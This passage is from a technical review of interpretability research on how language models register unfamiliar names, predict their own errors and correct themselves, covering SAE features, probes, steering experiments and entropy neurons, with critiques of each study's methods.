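The Karpathy case suggests more generally that the entity features may track whether a *name* is familiar rather than whether the model has the fact it needs. As with the trivia questions behind the H-Neurons, the labels can't rule this out, because a feature that responded only to fame would also get a high separation score.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names in four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used probes on whole activation vectors instead of sparse features. For athletes, probes separated 42 famous names from 42 invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. They separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so the result does not depend on invented names looking odd.

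The models' answers were far less reliable. Brzezinka sampled five one-sentence answers about each famous athlete and asked a strict judge whether they were true. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got all five right for none of the 42 athletes, and the largest model did so for 19. The strict judge also failed some answers that had been cut short, but under a more lenient standard the figures were still only 6 and 33. The small models often identified the person correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

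Among the famous athletes, the probes were much worse at separating reliable answers from unreliable ones. In the smallest model, the most evenly balanced comparison gave an AUROC of 0.584. In the largest it reached 0.929, but only nine athletes there had unreliable answers, and Brzezinka treats the result as only suggestive. With 42 names per model, the study can't rule out a signal for correctness, but it does show that a model can have a nearly perfect familiarity signal and still get most of the details wrong.

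That signal also hardly ever led the Bielik models to refuse or hedge. Of 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged, so a model can evidently register that a name is unfamiliar and still answer as if it were familiar.

Labelling facts instead of entities would give a fairer test. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) did this, applying separation scores to 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten facts in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the forgotten facts could still concern obscure entities, so the cleanest comparison would be between known and forgotten facts about the same entity. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) instead applies the scores to entities, with invented names such as Jaime Vasquez as the unknown ones, as part of a method for making a model forget chosen information.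 A feature could be selected this way just because it responds to unfamiliar names.

### Sparse features that predict wrong answers

Ferrando and colleagues recognised that entity recognition was not the same as being right, and they ran a separate search for features that predict errors. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, and left out questions that it refused. They read the features at the last step before the answer begins and compared average activations with a t-statistic:

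t = (mean on right answers − mean on wrong answers) / √(v_right/n_right + v_wrong/n_wrong),

where v is the variance and n the number of answers in each group. The chosen feature again had the best worst-case score across entity types, though players were missing because the model refused nearly all questions about them.

This feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. It also activates on general text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so the label "uncertainty" seems reasonable. But Ferrando and colleagues did not steer with the feature, so the evidence shows only that it predicts wrong answers.

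A feature could score this high by tracking only whether the model knows a name, much as the hypothetical neuron 512 detected errors only because it responded to medieval questions. If a model answered 70 of 100 questions about known names correctly and 20 of 100 about unknown ones, a feature active on exactly the unknown names would have an AUROC of about 0.75 as an error detector. An AUROC calculated only on known names would be more informative.

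A more recent detector selects features by their effect on particular words. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, worked with Gemma 2 9B and an SAE of 131,072 features per layer. They first looked for layers where false answers move away from the average feature pattern of true ones, and settled on layers 23 to 35. Within these layers they scored each feature by

C_i = f_i d_i · (u_wrong − u_right),

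where f_i d_i is what the feature contributes to the residual stream, and u_wrong and u_right are the output directions for the wrong and the right token. The score is positive if the feature directly favours the wrong token over the right one. They kept the 100 features with the largest average scores and trained an L1 classifier on them.

| Detector | AUROC on HaluEval (same source as training) | AUROC on TriviaQA (new source) |
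|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE, 100 selected features | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope, using dense activations | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| 100 random features from the same layers | 0.76 | 0.68 |

HalluSAE beats HaloScope, an earlier detector, by a large margin on familiar data but by only 1.5 points on TriviaQA, and the paper's own figures vary by more than that. In an appendix, HalluSAE scores 0.840 on TriviaQA and random features score 0.623. The selected features clearly beat random ones in both sets of figures, but the exact margin is uncertain.

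Chen, Fan and colleagues describe these features as mechanistically responsible for errors and treat the comparison with random features as evidence of causal influence. That comparison shows only that the selected features predict errors better than random ones do. The score C_i is each feature's calculated direct effect on the output, which excludes how later layers respond. The researchers did not remove the features or steer with them to see whether the answers changed.

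The features they single out also don't look much like a general signal of ignorance. One is linked to wrongly giving the year 1993, and another to confusing Edison with Tesla. These examples were chosen partly because their strongest activations fell on hallucinated answers, so it is unsurprising that nine or ten of each feature's top ten activations are hallucinations. A feature that promotes "1993" would detect errors perfectly in a dataset where 1993 is never the right answer, but poorly in one about events of that year.

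## Sparse features linked to self-correction

A model that begins an answer badly can still abandon it and start again. Researchers have also searched for sparse features behind this self-correction, but it is hard to study because it is rare in ordinary short answers and has its own vocabulary, such as "wait". A feature that is active just before a correction may represent the mistake, or it may only make such words more likely.

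### Restarts after steering off topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, dealt with this rarity by causing the mistakes themselves. They asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated sparse feature, such as one for cooking terms. They added the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token, so the steering lasted for the whole answer. For each feature, they tuned the strength so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100.

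Most steered answers never recovered, but sometimes the model stopped, announced a mistake and started again. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then restarted and gave a reasonable explanation, though with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response wherever it found an explicit restart and scored each attempt. This method misses recoveries that the model doesn't announce. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a judge that looked for those, but a human rater gave the cases it scored highest an average of only 3.3 out of 10, so they didn't use it for their results.

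Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. In four smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models), the rate of successful restarts was below 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 responses, so the restarts are a reaction to the steering.

The gap between the models is harder to interpret. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model 41% of the way through its layers and three of the smaller ones about 60% of the way through. They chose the earlier layer for the 70B model partly because it gave clearer recoveries. Steering earlier also leaves more layers in which the model can react. They accept that they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

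Llama-3.3-70B also restarts when it is steered without SAE features. When the researchers steered it towards the topics of random Wikipedia articles, it restarted successfully in 3.6% of 278 responses.

### Removing 26 features

To find features that might be involved, McKenzie and colleagues took one ordinary answer to each of the 38 questions and shuffled the answers so that every question had the wrong one. A search for features whose activity differed between the matched and shuffled pairs returned 26. Neither set of pairs contained any self-correction, so the search could only find features sensitive to whether an answer fits its question. The evidence that they affect restarts comes entirely from removing them during steering:

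| Questions | Features removed | Responses | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 38 | None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original 38 | All 26 | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original 38 | 26 random features (three sets) | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| New 20 | None | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| New 20 | All 26 | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| New 20 | The 18 more active off topic | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
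| New 20 | The 8 more active on topic | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% |

On the original questions, removing the 26 features prevented about a quarter of the restarts (roughly 90 of 360). The average score of first attempts hardly changed (26.3 before and 27.4 after), so the model had about as much to correct as before. This is reasonable evidence that the features help cause restarts, but they can't be essential, because about three quarters of the restarts still happened.

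The random features were about as active as the 26 in unsteered text. But in the off-topic part of responses that the model later corrected, the 26 were 4.4 times as active as in ordinary answers. The random features may have been much less active there, in which case removing them would have disturbed the model less at the point where restarts begin. Matching the random features on off-topic text would be a stricter control.

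McKenzie and colleagues had found the features using the original 38 questions, so they used the 20 new ones to check for overfitting. They report that removing the features reduced successful restarts by 30% to 45%, but their figures show a reduction of only 24% when all 26 were removed. That is a fall from about 12 successful restarts to 9, which is too few to establish much. Total restarts, successful or not, fell from about 23 to 14, which is more encouraging but could still be chance.

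McKenzie and colleagues originally called the features "off-topic detectors" and dropped the name after reviewers commented on it. Only about half of the features were clearly more active on off-topic text, and one was much more active on on-topic text. The automatically generated labels didn't fit the name well either. One of the features that responded most strongly to off-topic text is labelled as relating to acknowledgements sections in academic writing, while the activity of a feature labelled as expressing dismay or realising a mistake hardly differed between the two kinds of text.

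Results on the new questions gave another reason for caution. Removing the eight features that are more active on topic reduced restarts at least as much as removing all 26, but it should have made little difference if the features detected off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues now use the term "self-correction-associated latents" and don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

### The model's own text as a trigger

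A model could restart its answer because it detects the disturbance in its activations, or because the text it has already written plainly doesn't answer the question. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues used the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers as the start of the same model's reply, this time without steering.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the off-topic text, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model restarted on the same questions 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts helped. The steered figure is low partly because this comparison excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early. Even so, the off-topic text alone can cause restarts, so they are not evidence that the model detects the steering.

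McKenzie and colleagues think the more interesting question is how the model stays on topic afterwards, while the steering continues. They compared three conditions in 447 cases of successful self-correction, using a separate relevance score:

| What came before the scored text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with steering on | 8.7 |
| On-topic text as long as the corrected passage, then steering | 30.4 |
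| The model's own restart, with steering on | 54.5 |

The on-topic text raised the score by 21.8 points, and the model's own restart raised it by 45.8. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that having recent on-topic text to continue from explains about half of the recovery. The other half could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism.

The last row's score may partly reflect how the cases were selected. The study defined its 447 cases as ones in which the restart had improved the answer, so the last row contains only successes, while the other two rows include whatever the model wrote. This selection would raise the last score even if restarting had no special effect. Generating several new continuations from the point just after each restart phrase, and counting all of them, could avoid the problem.

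### Features before the word "wait"

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often correct themselves without steering. These corrections frequently begin with "wait". In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for features that make this word more or less likely in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

They used a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained jointly on two models, in this case the reasoning model and the base model it came from. The crosscoder reads both models' residual streams at the same token and produces one list of feature activities, f_1, f_2 and so on. It then rebuilds each stream from that list, using separate directions for each model:

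x_base ≈ b_base + f_1 d_1,base + f_2 d_2,base + …

x_reasoning ≈ b_reasoning + f_1 d_1,reasoning + f_2 d_2,reasoning + …

A feature probably arose during reasoning training if its direction vector is long in the reasoning model and close to zero in the base model. If the vector is long in both models, they share the feature.

Testing all 32,768 features by removing them one at a time would have been slow, so Troitskii and colleagues estimated each feature's effect with

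score_i = f_i (d_i,reasoning · ∇M),

where M is the total probability that the next token is some form of "wait", and ∇M gives the rate at which M changes along each axis of the residual stream. If f_i is 2 and the product in brackets is 0.01, the feature adds about two percentage points to the probability of "wait". They averaged this score over 620 pieces of reasoning, each cut off just before its first "wait", and kept the 50 highest and 50 lowest features.

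The highest-scoring features were mostly active on "wait" and "But" where the model was backtracking. Steering with them often produced strings of "wait"s. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features contribute directly to the model producing "wait", and say it is unclear whether they can trigger any particular kind of reasoning.

The features that made "wait" less likely had more varied effects. Steering with some of them made the model return to its first approach, express uncertainty or finish with an answer. But all these examples come from one question, about finding three primes that add up to 100.

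The researchers then steered with four features, one at a time, on 100 maths problems. The unsteered model had used "wait" on all of these problems and got 81 of them right:

| Feature | Effect on "wait" in the search | Correct out of 100 | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Less likely | 84 | +28% |
| 744 | Less likely | 81 | +39% |
| 25929 | Less likely | 79 | +21% |
| 31748 | More likely | 61 | +45% |

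Pushing the model along each of the four features made it write more, but none clearly made it more accurate, since a difference of three problems is well within chance. The one feature from the "wait"-promoting group made it much less accurate. The pushes lasted for the first 100 tokens and were one and a half times as long as the residual vector. The study reports no comparison with random directions, so the fall to 61 may be damage that any push of that size would cause.

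Other work suggests that reasoning training uses representations that already exist in the base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking when added to the reasoning version of the model but not to the base model. This direction is probably one of several triggers, and most of the mechanism remains unknown.

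In *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models* (2025), amplifying selected activations did not reliably produce self-reflection until the researchers also inserted the word "wait". They measured self-reflection by counting responses that contained phrases such as "wait", so the inserted word may have raised the count by itself. But accuracy also improved, and counting the inserted word can't explain that.

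### Reasoning or its typical words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the common practice of calling a feature a reasoning feature if its activity differs greatly between reasoning text and ordinary text. They argue that sparse autoencoders tend to pick up a recurring word rather than the more varied activity that accompanies it.

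The argument follows from the penalty on feature activity. Suppose the decoder's directions are at right angles to each other and h_i is the amount of the signal along direction i. For positive h_i, the SAE should choose the activity f_i that minimises

(h_i − f_i)² + λ f_i,

which gives f_i = h_i − λ/2, or zero if h_i is smaller than λ/2. Negative amounts shrink towards zero in the same way.

In a simplified example, the word "wait" contributes 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning signal also has length 1 but is spread over 100 directions, with a typical amount of 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.4, the SAE removes any amount below 0.2. The "wait" signal shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length, while the rest keeps only about 1%. Real SAEs are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues present this only as a reason to run tests.

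The main test used the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text in each combination of model, layer and dataset. A few of the words most associated with each feature were then inserted into ordinary text. Activity rose in 45% to 90% of the features, counting rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, it rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations in 23 to 66 of each 100 features, a large effect for two or three inserted phrases.

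Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the remaining features, using another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate hypotheses about what each feature responded to. Gemini then wrote ordinary text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning text that should not. After up to ten rounds, none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook explanations.

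A score of zero out of 248 would be more convincing if the study had included a feature that ought to pass. A persistent search for counterexamples might find some for almost any feature, including one that does track reasoning. The paraphrase test is also difficult for self-correction, because a paraphrase that removes every sign of the model changing its mind may remove the correction itself. Ma and colleagues don't rule out that reasoning depends on many features together.

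The paper's small steering test didn't support the features either. Steering one of the top three features in Gemma 3 12B lowered accuracy on a set of science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, and steering each of the other two also lowered it. The paper calls the changes minimal, which is true of only one of the three features.

Labels based on success have a related problem. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a score for each attempt. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters, was 0.005 across all 16,384 features. It was 0.79 when they plotted the attempts using only the features they had selected as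 best separating the groups.

Most of that jump comes from choosing features for their separation and then measuring separation on the same data. An SAE trained on general text scored only 0.02 after a similar selection. The groups also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning quality. 99% of the good attempts and 69% of the bad ones put a final answer in a box, and 17% of the bad attempts never closed the reasoning section. A classifier that used only length and these two cues had an AUROC of 0.70.

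Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the SAE had mostly learned whether a solution was complete. That may be slightly too strong, because a classifier based on word counts still scored 0.83 after they removed the answer-formatting words, so other differences in wording must matter too. Either way, a feature can look like a marker of good reasoning for superficial reasons. For example, Troitskii and colleagues found a feature that is active on the final answers to maths problems, and it would probably have seemed to mark good reasoning in this dataset.

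### Arithmetic errors that a probe can detect

Arithmetic avoids some of these problems because the right answer is always known and the model's working can have a fixed format. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and trained probes on the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. The best probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the answer's first digit would be right, on a set in which half the answers were wrong.

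Other probes predicted the *correct* first digit from the same activations, again with over 90% accuracy. Since half the model's answers were wrong, these probes must have predicted the correct digit for at least 80% of the errors. They don't seem to have done this by adding the numbers themselves, because probes could read both numbers almost perfectly at layer 5 but could read the correct result only much later. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model has partial, noisy information about the right answer that it doesn't fully use.

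Without retraining, the error detectors were also about 85% accurate on addition steps within word problems. Sun and colleagues then used one detector to trigger corrections. Out of 685 steps, it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, they added a sentence telling the model that the step looked suspicious and asking it to redo the calculation.

The best wording fixed 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%), and a more detailed message fixed only 11. The procedure is safe, because almost no right answers changed. The model could still see the wrong result when it tried again and may have copied it. Deleting the result before asking for a new one would test this. The gap between detecting and correcting errors resembles the one between detecting and preventing hallucinations, although here the model's activations did contain information about the right answer.

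### Detecting an error, writing "wait" and repairing it

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured how often a model detects its own errors and how often it corrects them. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. It flagged 32% of its wrong answers as wrong and accepted the other 68%. It then changed 97% of the flagged answers and 27% of the accepted ones, but only about 28% to 40% of the changes produced a right answer. Out of every 100 wrong answers, the model therefore changed about 49 and corrected between 14 and 20.

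A probe at the line break after the first answer predicted which errors the model would flag with an AUROC of 0.958, but the same kind of probe reached only 0.614 when predicting which changed answers would be right. Kumaran and colleagues emphasise that the lower score still beats the model's stated confidence and token probabilities, which did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. If so, the signal is weak compared with the one for detecting errors.

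A model's writing "wait" does not reliably show that it has detected or corrected an error. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that a "wait" before a jump in the probability of the answer tends to introduce a new line of thought, while one after the jump mostly introduces a check of a solution the model has already reached. In *ReflCtrl* (2025), suppressing unnecessary reflection shortened the reasoning by up to 43.2% without loss of accuracy, so much of the reflection was not correcting errors.

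McKenzie and colleagues also made models restart more often, but the restarts were no more successful. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about half of the restarts helped with or without this instruction. Llama-3.1-8B likewise restarted more often as the share of self-correction examples in its training data increased, but the success rate of its restarts stayed flat.

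Language models can correct themselves without saying so. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in their internal activations instead of in words. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. About half of these switches led to the correct answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), models without special reasoning training also recovered from errors that researchers had planted in their written working. Sometimes they made an explicit correction, and sometimes they continued from the right value without mentioning the error.

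Corrections also seem to have more than one trigger. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a blind spot in which models often fail to correct errors in their own output. Steering along a direction related to who is speaking in the conversation and adding the word "Wait" each made correction more common. The two effects were nearly independent, so a search for the features behind one could easily miss those behind the other.

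### The search for single neurons

A search of arXiv found no study that isolates single neurons for self-correction. The closest work studies how models check an answer, which is only the first step in correcting it. *The Validation Gap* (2025) finds that attention heads that compare digits matter most for detecting arithmetic errors.

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines neurons in a 3-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. After each attempt, the model writes either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number. The researchers trained probes to distinguish the two cases, then selected the 50 neurons in each layer whose output vectors aligned most closely with the "works" direction.

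Zeroing these neurons throughout the second half of the network made the model less certain that a correct solution worked, but "this" usually remained its most likely next word. Zeroing the neurons for "not" as well disrupted checking more, even though those neurons are supposedly inactive when a solution is right. This happens because the SiLU activation function gives inactive neurons slightly negative values, so a "not" neuron that appears to be off still makes "not" less likely and helps the model recognise a correct solution.

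Disabling three of the model's 576 attention heads almost always stopped it from recognising correct solutions. These heads attend to the target number in the question, and without them most of the "works" neurons became nearly inactive. The neurons therefore seem to pass on the result of an earlier comparison. When Lee and colleagues disabled a much larger set of heads in a general 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, they disrupted its first check but not its ability to correct itself. The model usually rejected the correct solution at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it.

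The strongest results for individual neurons come from a simpler task. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) asked four models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In Llama-3-8B, giving one neuron the activation it had on the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53%. In the other three models, doing this to two neurons reduced it by 54% to 57%. These effects are large for so few neurons, but the models were judging supplied statements and did not have to correct anything. Similarly, the few neurons that Liu, Li and Wu found in Qwen3.5-2B affect whether the model corrects a user's false premise, rather than its own error.

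Ahmad and colleagues also give a reason why a search for correction neurons might miss some. Many later units counteract the verdict in proportion to the signal from these neurons. If a neuron adds 5 to the score for the right answer and later units subtract 2 in response, removing the neuron also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. A neuron could therefore make a larger direct contribution than the effect of zeroing it suggests. For self-correction, nobody seems to have done even the basic experiment, which would be to rank neurons by their effect on whether a model corrects its own mistake and then zero the top candidates.

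## What a neuron's weights reveal about its role

Most searches for hallucination neurons start from a behaviour and look for units active when it occurs, but researchers can also start from the weights. A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, so they can work out which tokens it makes more or less likely without running any prompts. This approach has given a fairly complete account of what a few neurons in the last layer of several models do. These neurons adjust the model's confidence, and researchers using a probe could easily mistake them for hallucination neurons. Researchers disagree about whether most neurons' roles can be understood from their weights in this way, and the debate revived in late 2026.

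### Neurons that lower confidence

Some neurons in the last layer have unusually long output vectors, yet they hardly change any token's score directly. Training penalises large weights, so a long vector should do something useful. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out what these "entropy neurons" do.

The explanation depends on the model's last step. After the final layer, the model rescales the residual stream x to a standard size, which is called normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

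logits = W_U x / s(x),

where s(x) measures the size of x. Suppose an entropy neuron adds a vector v in a direction that W_U almost ignores, so that W_U v is close to zero. Then

logits = W_U (x + v) / s(x + v) ≈ [s(x) / s(x + v)] × (original logits).

Adding v to the stream x makes it longer but has no direct effect on any token's score, so dividing by the new length shrinks all the logits by the same factor. If x has length 10 and v has length 17.3 at right angles to it, the new length is √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20, and every logit roughly halves.

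The model turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. In this example with three tokens, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Loss if this token comes next | Halved logit | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 87% | 0.14 | 2 | 67% | 0.41 |
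| B | 2 | 12% | 2.14 | 1 | 24% | 1.41 |
| C | 0 | 2% | 4.14 | 0 | 9% | 2.41 |

Token A is still the most likely, but its probability is lower. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits. Halving the logits raises the loss by 0.27 if A is right and lowers it by 1.73 if C is right, so it hedges against confident mistakes.

Stolfo and colleagues checked that the output vectors really do point where W_U barely responds. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and W_U has almost no response to about a dozen directions in it. They measured the share of each output vector's length that lies in those directions:

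ρ_j = ‖V₀ᵀ w_j‖ / ‖w_j‖,

where V₀ holds the dozen directions. A random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.13. The six entropy neurons they studied had output vectors almost entirely within those directions, so their ρ was close to 1.

The researchers then held each neuron at its average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its scale fixed. For 100 random neurons, the loss changed by about the same amount in both versions. For the entropy neurons, it changed much less with the scale fixed, as expected if they act mainly through the normalisation. About 80% of their effect came through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models. The account therefore leaves most of the effect unexplained in Gemma, one of the model families in which Gao and colleagues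 looked for H-Neurons.

The strongest example in GPT-2 Small is neuron 2378 of the last layer. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the model did slightly better on tokens it was already predicting correctly and worse on tokens where it was confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active on repeated text, where the model can copy what came before and predicts with high confidence. Capping the neuron reduced entropy by up to 70% on passages of 100 tokens repeated word for word, and by up to 20% on natural repeats of six tokens. Disabling one attention head that detects repetition lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4, so the neuron's lowering of confidence depends at least partly on a signal from earlier in the network.

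Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the same mechanism by removing the normalisation. They replaced its changing scale with a constant, one layer at a time, while briefly retraining GPT-2 models. The confidence neurons became inactive, as expected under this account. The models' average loss rose by only about 0.03 to 0.1 on text resembling their training data, so the hedge seems to be a fairly small refinement. However, the largest model became extremely overconfident on a few sequences from a broader collection of text. This raised its average loss on that collection to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model, although the median loss hardly changed. Losing the hedge could explain this, but those sequences also contained tokens absent from the retraining data.

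The same study found a more general problem with reading a component's role from its weights. A common shortcut multiplies a component's output by W_U and treats the scale of the normalisation as fixed. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, this estimate was off by an average of about half the true effect. An entropy neuron would score near zero on this measure. Searches like HalluSAE's, which rank units by how directly they favour one token over another, would therefore miss such neurons.

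### Neurons that follow word frequency

When a model has little idea what comes next, a sensible fallback is to predict common words. Stolfo and colleagues found "token frequency neurons", which move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of words in the training text. They act along the direction

v_i = log p_i − (average of log p over the vocabulary),

where p_i is the frequency of token i. Adding c times this vector to the logits favours common tokens. If one token is 100 times as common as another, a c of 0.5 multiplies the odds in its favour by 100^0.5, or 10.

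The researchers again ablated neurons in two ways, this time holding the logits' position along v fixed in one version. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, holding it fixed removed about 60% of the effect of the neurons that relied on it most. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M brings the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies by making common tokens less likely, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them even more often than their frequency justifies. Working out this neuron's role therefore requires knowing what the model predicts without it, as well as the neuron's output vector.

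Unlike pure rescaling, these neurons can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Canberra" a logit of 3.0 and "Sydney" 2.8, and that Sydney is ten times as common in the training text. A c of 0.1 adds 0.23 to Sydney's logit relative to Canberra's, which makes the wrong answer more likely. Such a neuron would contribute to a false answer without containing any information about Australia or truth.

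### How a probe could confuse confidence with hallucination

A model tends to be less sure when it is wrong, so a neuron that tracks uncertainty will often predict errors. If an entropy neuron were active on 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, its AUROC as a hallucination detector would be 0.70. Its long output vector would also make the H-Neuron search more likely to select it.

Switching off such a neuron would not correct any answers in a model that always outputs its most probable token, because dividing all the logits by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Vaddi and Vaddi's models used this method, and zeroing H-Neurons had no measurable effect on their accuracy. But if a model samples its answers, the same neuron could seem to cause hallucination. In the example above, halving the logits raises the chance of an answer other than A from 13% to 33%.

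This explanation can't cover all the H-Neurons. The two that recurred across the most datasets in the Gemma 3 4B study are in layers 16 and 26 of 34, whereas Stolfo and colleagues studied only neurons in the last layer. An entropy neuron could also mark correct answers, as neuron 2378 probably would on repeated text, where the model is usually confident and correct. Researchers could determine whether any last-layer H-Neuron is an entropy neuron by calculating ρ from the weights.

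Some evidence suggests that entropy neurons affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. Holding the entropy neurons at their average activation switched the model from one source to the other more often than doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons. Gao and colleagues counted choosing a false passage over stored knowledge as a form of over-compliance, so an intervention on confidence neurons could show up as a change in compliance. However, pure rescaling can't reverse a model's preference between two tokens. If the models always chose their most probable token, the neurons must also have had some direct effect on the logits.

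### The case against neurons as units

Entropy neurons are unusually easy to understand because their output vectors point in distinctive directions. For years, most researchers thought ordinary neurons would be much harder to interpret, since so many of them respond to unrelated inputs. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two bleak early results, both from 2023. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

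Superposition explains why this might happen even in a well-trained network. Two random directions in a d-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. If 100 features are active at once, their combined interference with the readout of another feature is roughly √100 × 0.016 = 0.16, which is small compared with a signal of 1. The network can therefore store far more than 4,096 features if few are active at a time, but those features can't all align with individual neurons.

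A truth feature might be spread over many neurons. If it is a direction of length 1 with a component of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, any nine of them carry 9% of its squared length. All nine could predict errors, and a search might report them as the hallucination neurons even though the other 91 are part of the same feature.

Some evidence from image models also supports looking at combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the principal components of their activations. The components explained the network's behaviour more completely and were easier for people to interpret. This is only weak evidence about H-Neurons, because AlexNet is very different from a modern language model.

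### The case against sparse features as units

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover the features that superposition hides, but there is no unique set to recover, because the result depends on how researchers train the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same activations. Some features in the larger SAEs captured information that the smaller ones had missed. The researchers also trained another SAE on the feature directions themselves and found that many features broke down into others. For example, a feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". A feature for unknown entities could likewise be one unit in a small SAE and several in a larger one.

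SAEs also lose some of the information the model uses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that passing the residual stream at one layer through one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. By this measure, the loss looks far more serious than a small rise in prediction error would suggest, though the estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves and newer SAEs may do better.

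Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether a direction needs to have one meaning. He trained a single steering vector that makes a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but together steer towards an unrelated third one. These results show that the effect of steering strongly can be a poor guide to the effect of steering weakly. They don't show that features found by an SAE behave this way, because Hewitt deliberately searched for vectors with these properties. The steered replies about Leo Barnhorst, which went from refusal to confident invention as the strength increased, are a milder example of how effects can change with strength.

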